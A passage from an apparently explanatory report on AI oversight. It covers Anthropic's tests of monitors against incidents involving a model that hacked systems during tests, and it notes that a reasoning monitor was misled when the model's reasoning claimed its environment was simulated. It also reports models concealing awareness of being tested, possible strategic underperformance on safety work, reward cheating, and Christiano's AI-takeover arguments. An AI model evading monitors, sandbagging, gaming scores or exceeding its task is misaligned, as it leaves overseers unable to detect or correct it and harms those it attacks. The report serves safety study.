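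Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that can block an action as it happens | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Security classifiers released with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
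| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

The last monitor missed the worst case because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Anthropic staff had reached much the same conclusion in July. The human check and the AI check had the same weakness because both relied on the model's account of what it was doing.

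One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a way to make checks more independent. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results of the original's actions, without the reasoning that led up to them. The copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the original had been during the incident. They were the same model as the original, so the difference in this case came from what they were shown. A company might therefore gain more by showing reviewers different evidence than by having a different model read the same transcript.

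These results don't establish how often the monitors would fail in future. A monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents has a 5% chance of catching three out of three. Anthropic also ran the tests after it knew what had happened, and the successful monitors may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, every time the newer models were willing to do so, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

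The incidents involved single agents doing tasks that required hacking, without the safeguards that Anthropic gives its released models. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue goals beyond the exercise, and it believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that a research agent would sabotage a safety assessment. They are better evidence for Bowkis and colleagues' claim that capable people using AI tools can reach a mistaken and overly reassuring conclusion from a model's work. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

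### When a model's reasoning becomes less informative

Monitors that read a model's reasoning are among the few tools that could distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Lermen cites a joint paper in which researchers from most of the major laboratories call such monitoring a real opportunity for safety. But models don't always write down what influences them. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, measurements of its internal activity suggested that it recognised it was being tested in 29% of transcripts, but it mentioned this in only about 1%.

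OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. Monitorability is, roughly, how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions whether it is misbehaving. A decline suggests that this way of checking models has become less reliable, but it is not a specific case of misbehavior that people or software caught or missed. It also does not mean that the model is less aligned, since a well-behaved model that explained itself poorly would be hard to monitor too.

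It does make other findings harder to interpret, such as an OpenAI model's lower performance on coding tasks framed as safety research. Researchers would normally read the model's written reasoning to find out whether it underperformed strategically. The less they can learn from that reasoning, the more they have to depend on readings of the model's internal activity or on repeated experiments like Anthropic's, both of which take more expertise.

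Developers have some control over whether a model's reasoning stays readable. Researchers are working on models that reason partly in numbers rather than words, and Lermen warns that automated researchers told to improve efficiency might adopt such designs. He recommends that companies track whether their training keeps reasoning readable if their oversight depends on it.

### Christiano's lectures

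Paul Christiano gave the most prominent recent statement of these worries in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November 2026. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, in which a model learns from human ratings. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke for himself in the lectures.

Christiano's central claim, reported in Christiano and Wiblin, is that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and people could no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic government policies.

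In Wiblin's summary, Christiano argues that scoring models during training makes them want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. This is close to Bowkis and colleagues' point about optimisation pressure, except that Christiano expects models to pursue the score as a goal. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

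He also predicted in October that much of AI development would soon be extremely hard for people to follow, so they would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In a podcast a week after the lectures, he said that companies' risk assessment was probably "not mature enough to notice when things are starting to go off the rails" (quoted in Zvi, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026).

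Even so, Christiano's hopes rest partly on automated alignment research. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. His own organisation is working on a theoretical alternative, but BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

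Christiano's estimates are, as he says, personal judgements, and they have changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In the November podcast he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Between those estimates, AI had made a burst of progress in mathematics, and METR had reported faster improvement at Anthropic. Both developments are evidence of how fast AI is advancing, but not direct evidence of whether checks would fail.

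A central disagreement is whether an incident like the one at Hugging Face could grow until it was irreversible. Zvi finds the mechanism plausible but doubts that most people accept it. He lists several ways it might end sooner, such as the agents no longer caring once they had their score, or people noticing in time. In July, people did notice within days, but the agents had apparently not tried hard to hide from the company they attacked.

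Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, is less pessimistic than their paper might suggest. In a June interview that Reed summarises, he said the companies' alignment plans might work, but that compelling evidence was missing for the step from human-level to superhuman systems. In an August debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the companies' plans, said that current human institutions could not align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026). By then Irving had left the AI Security Institute and was chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation.
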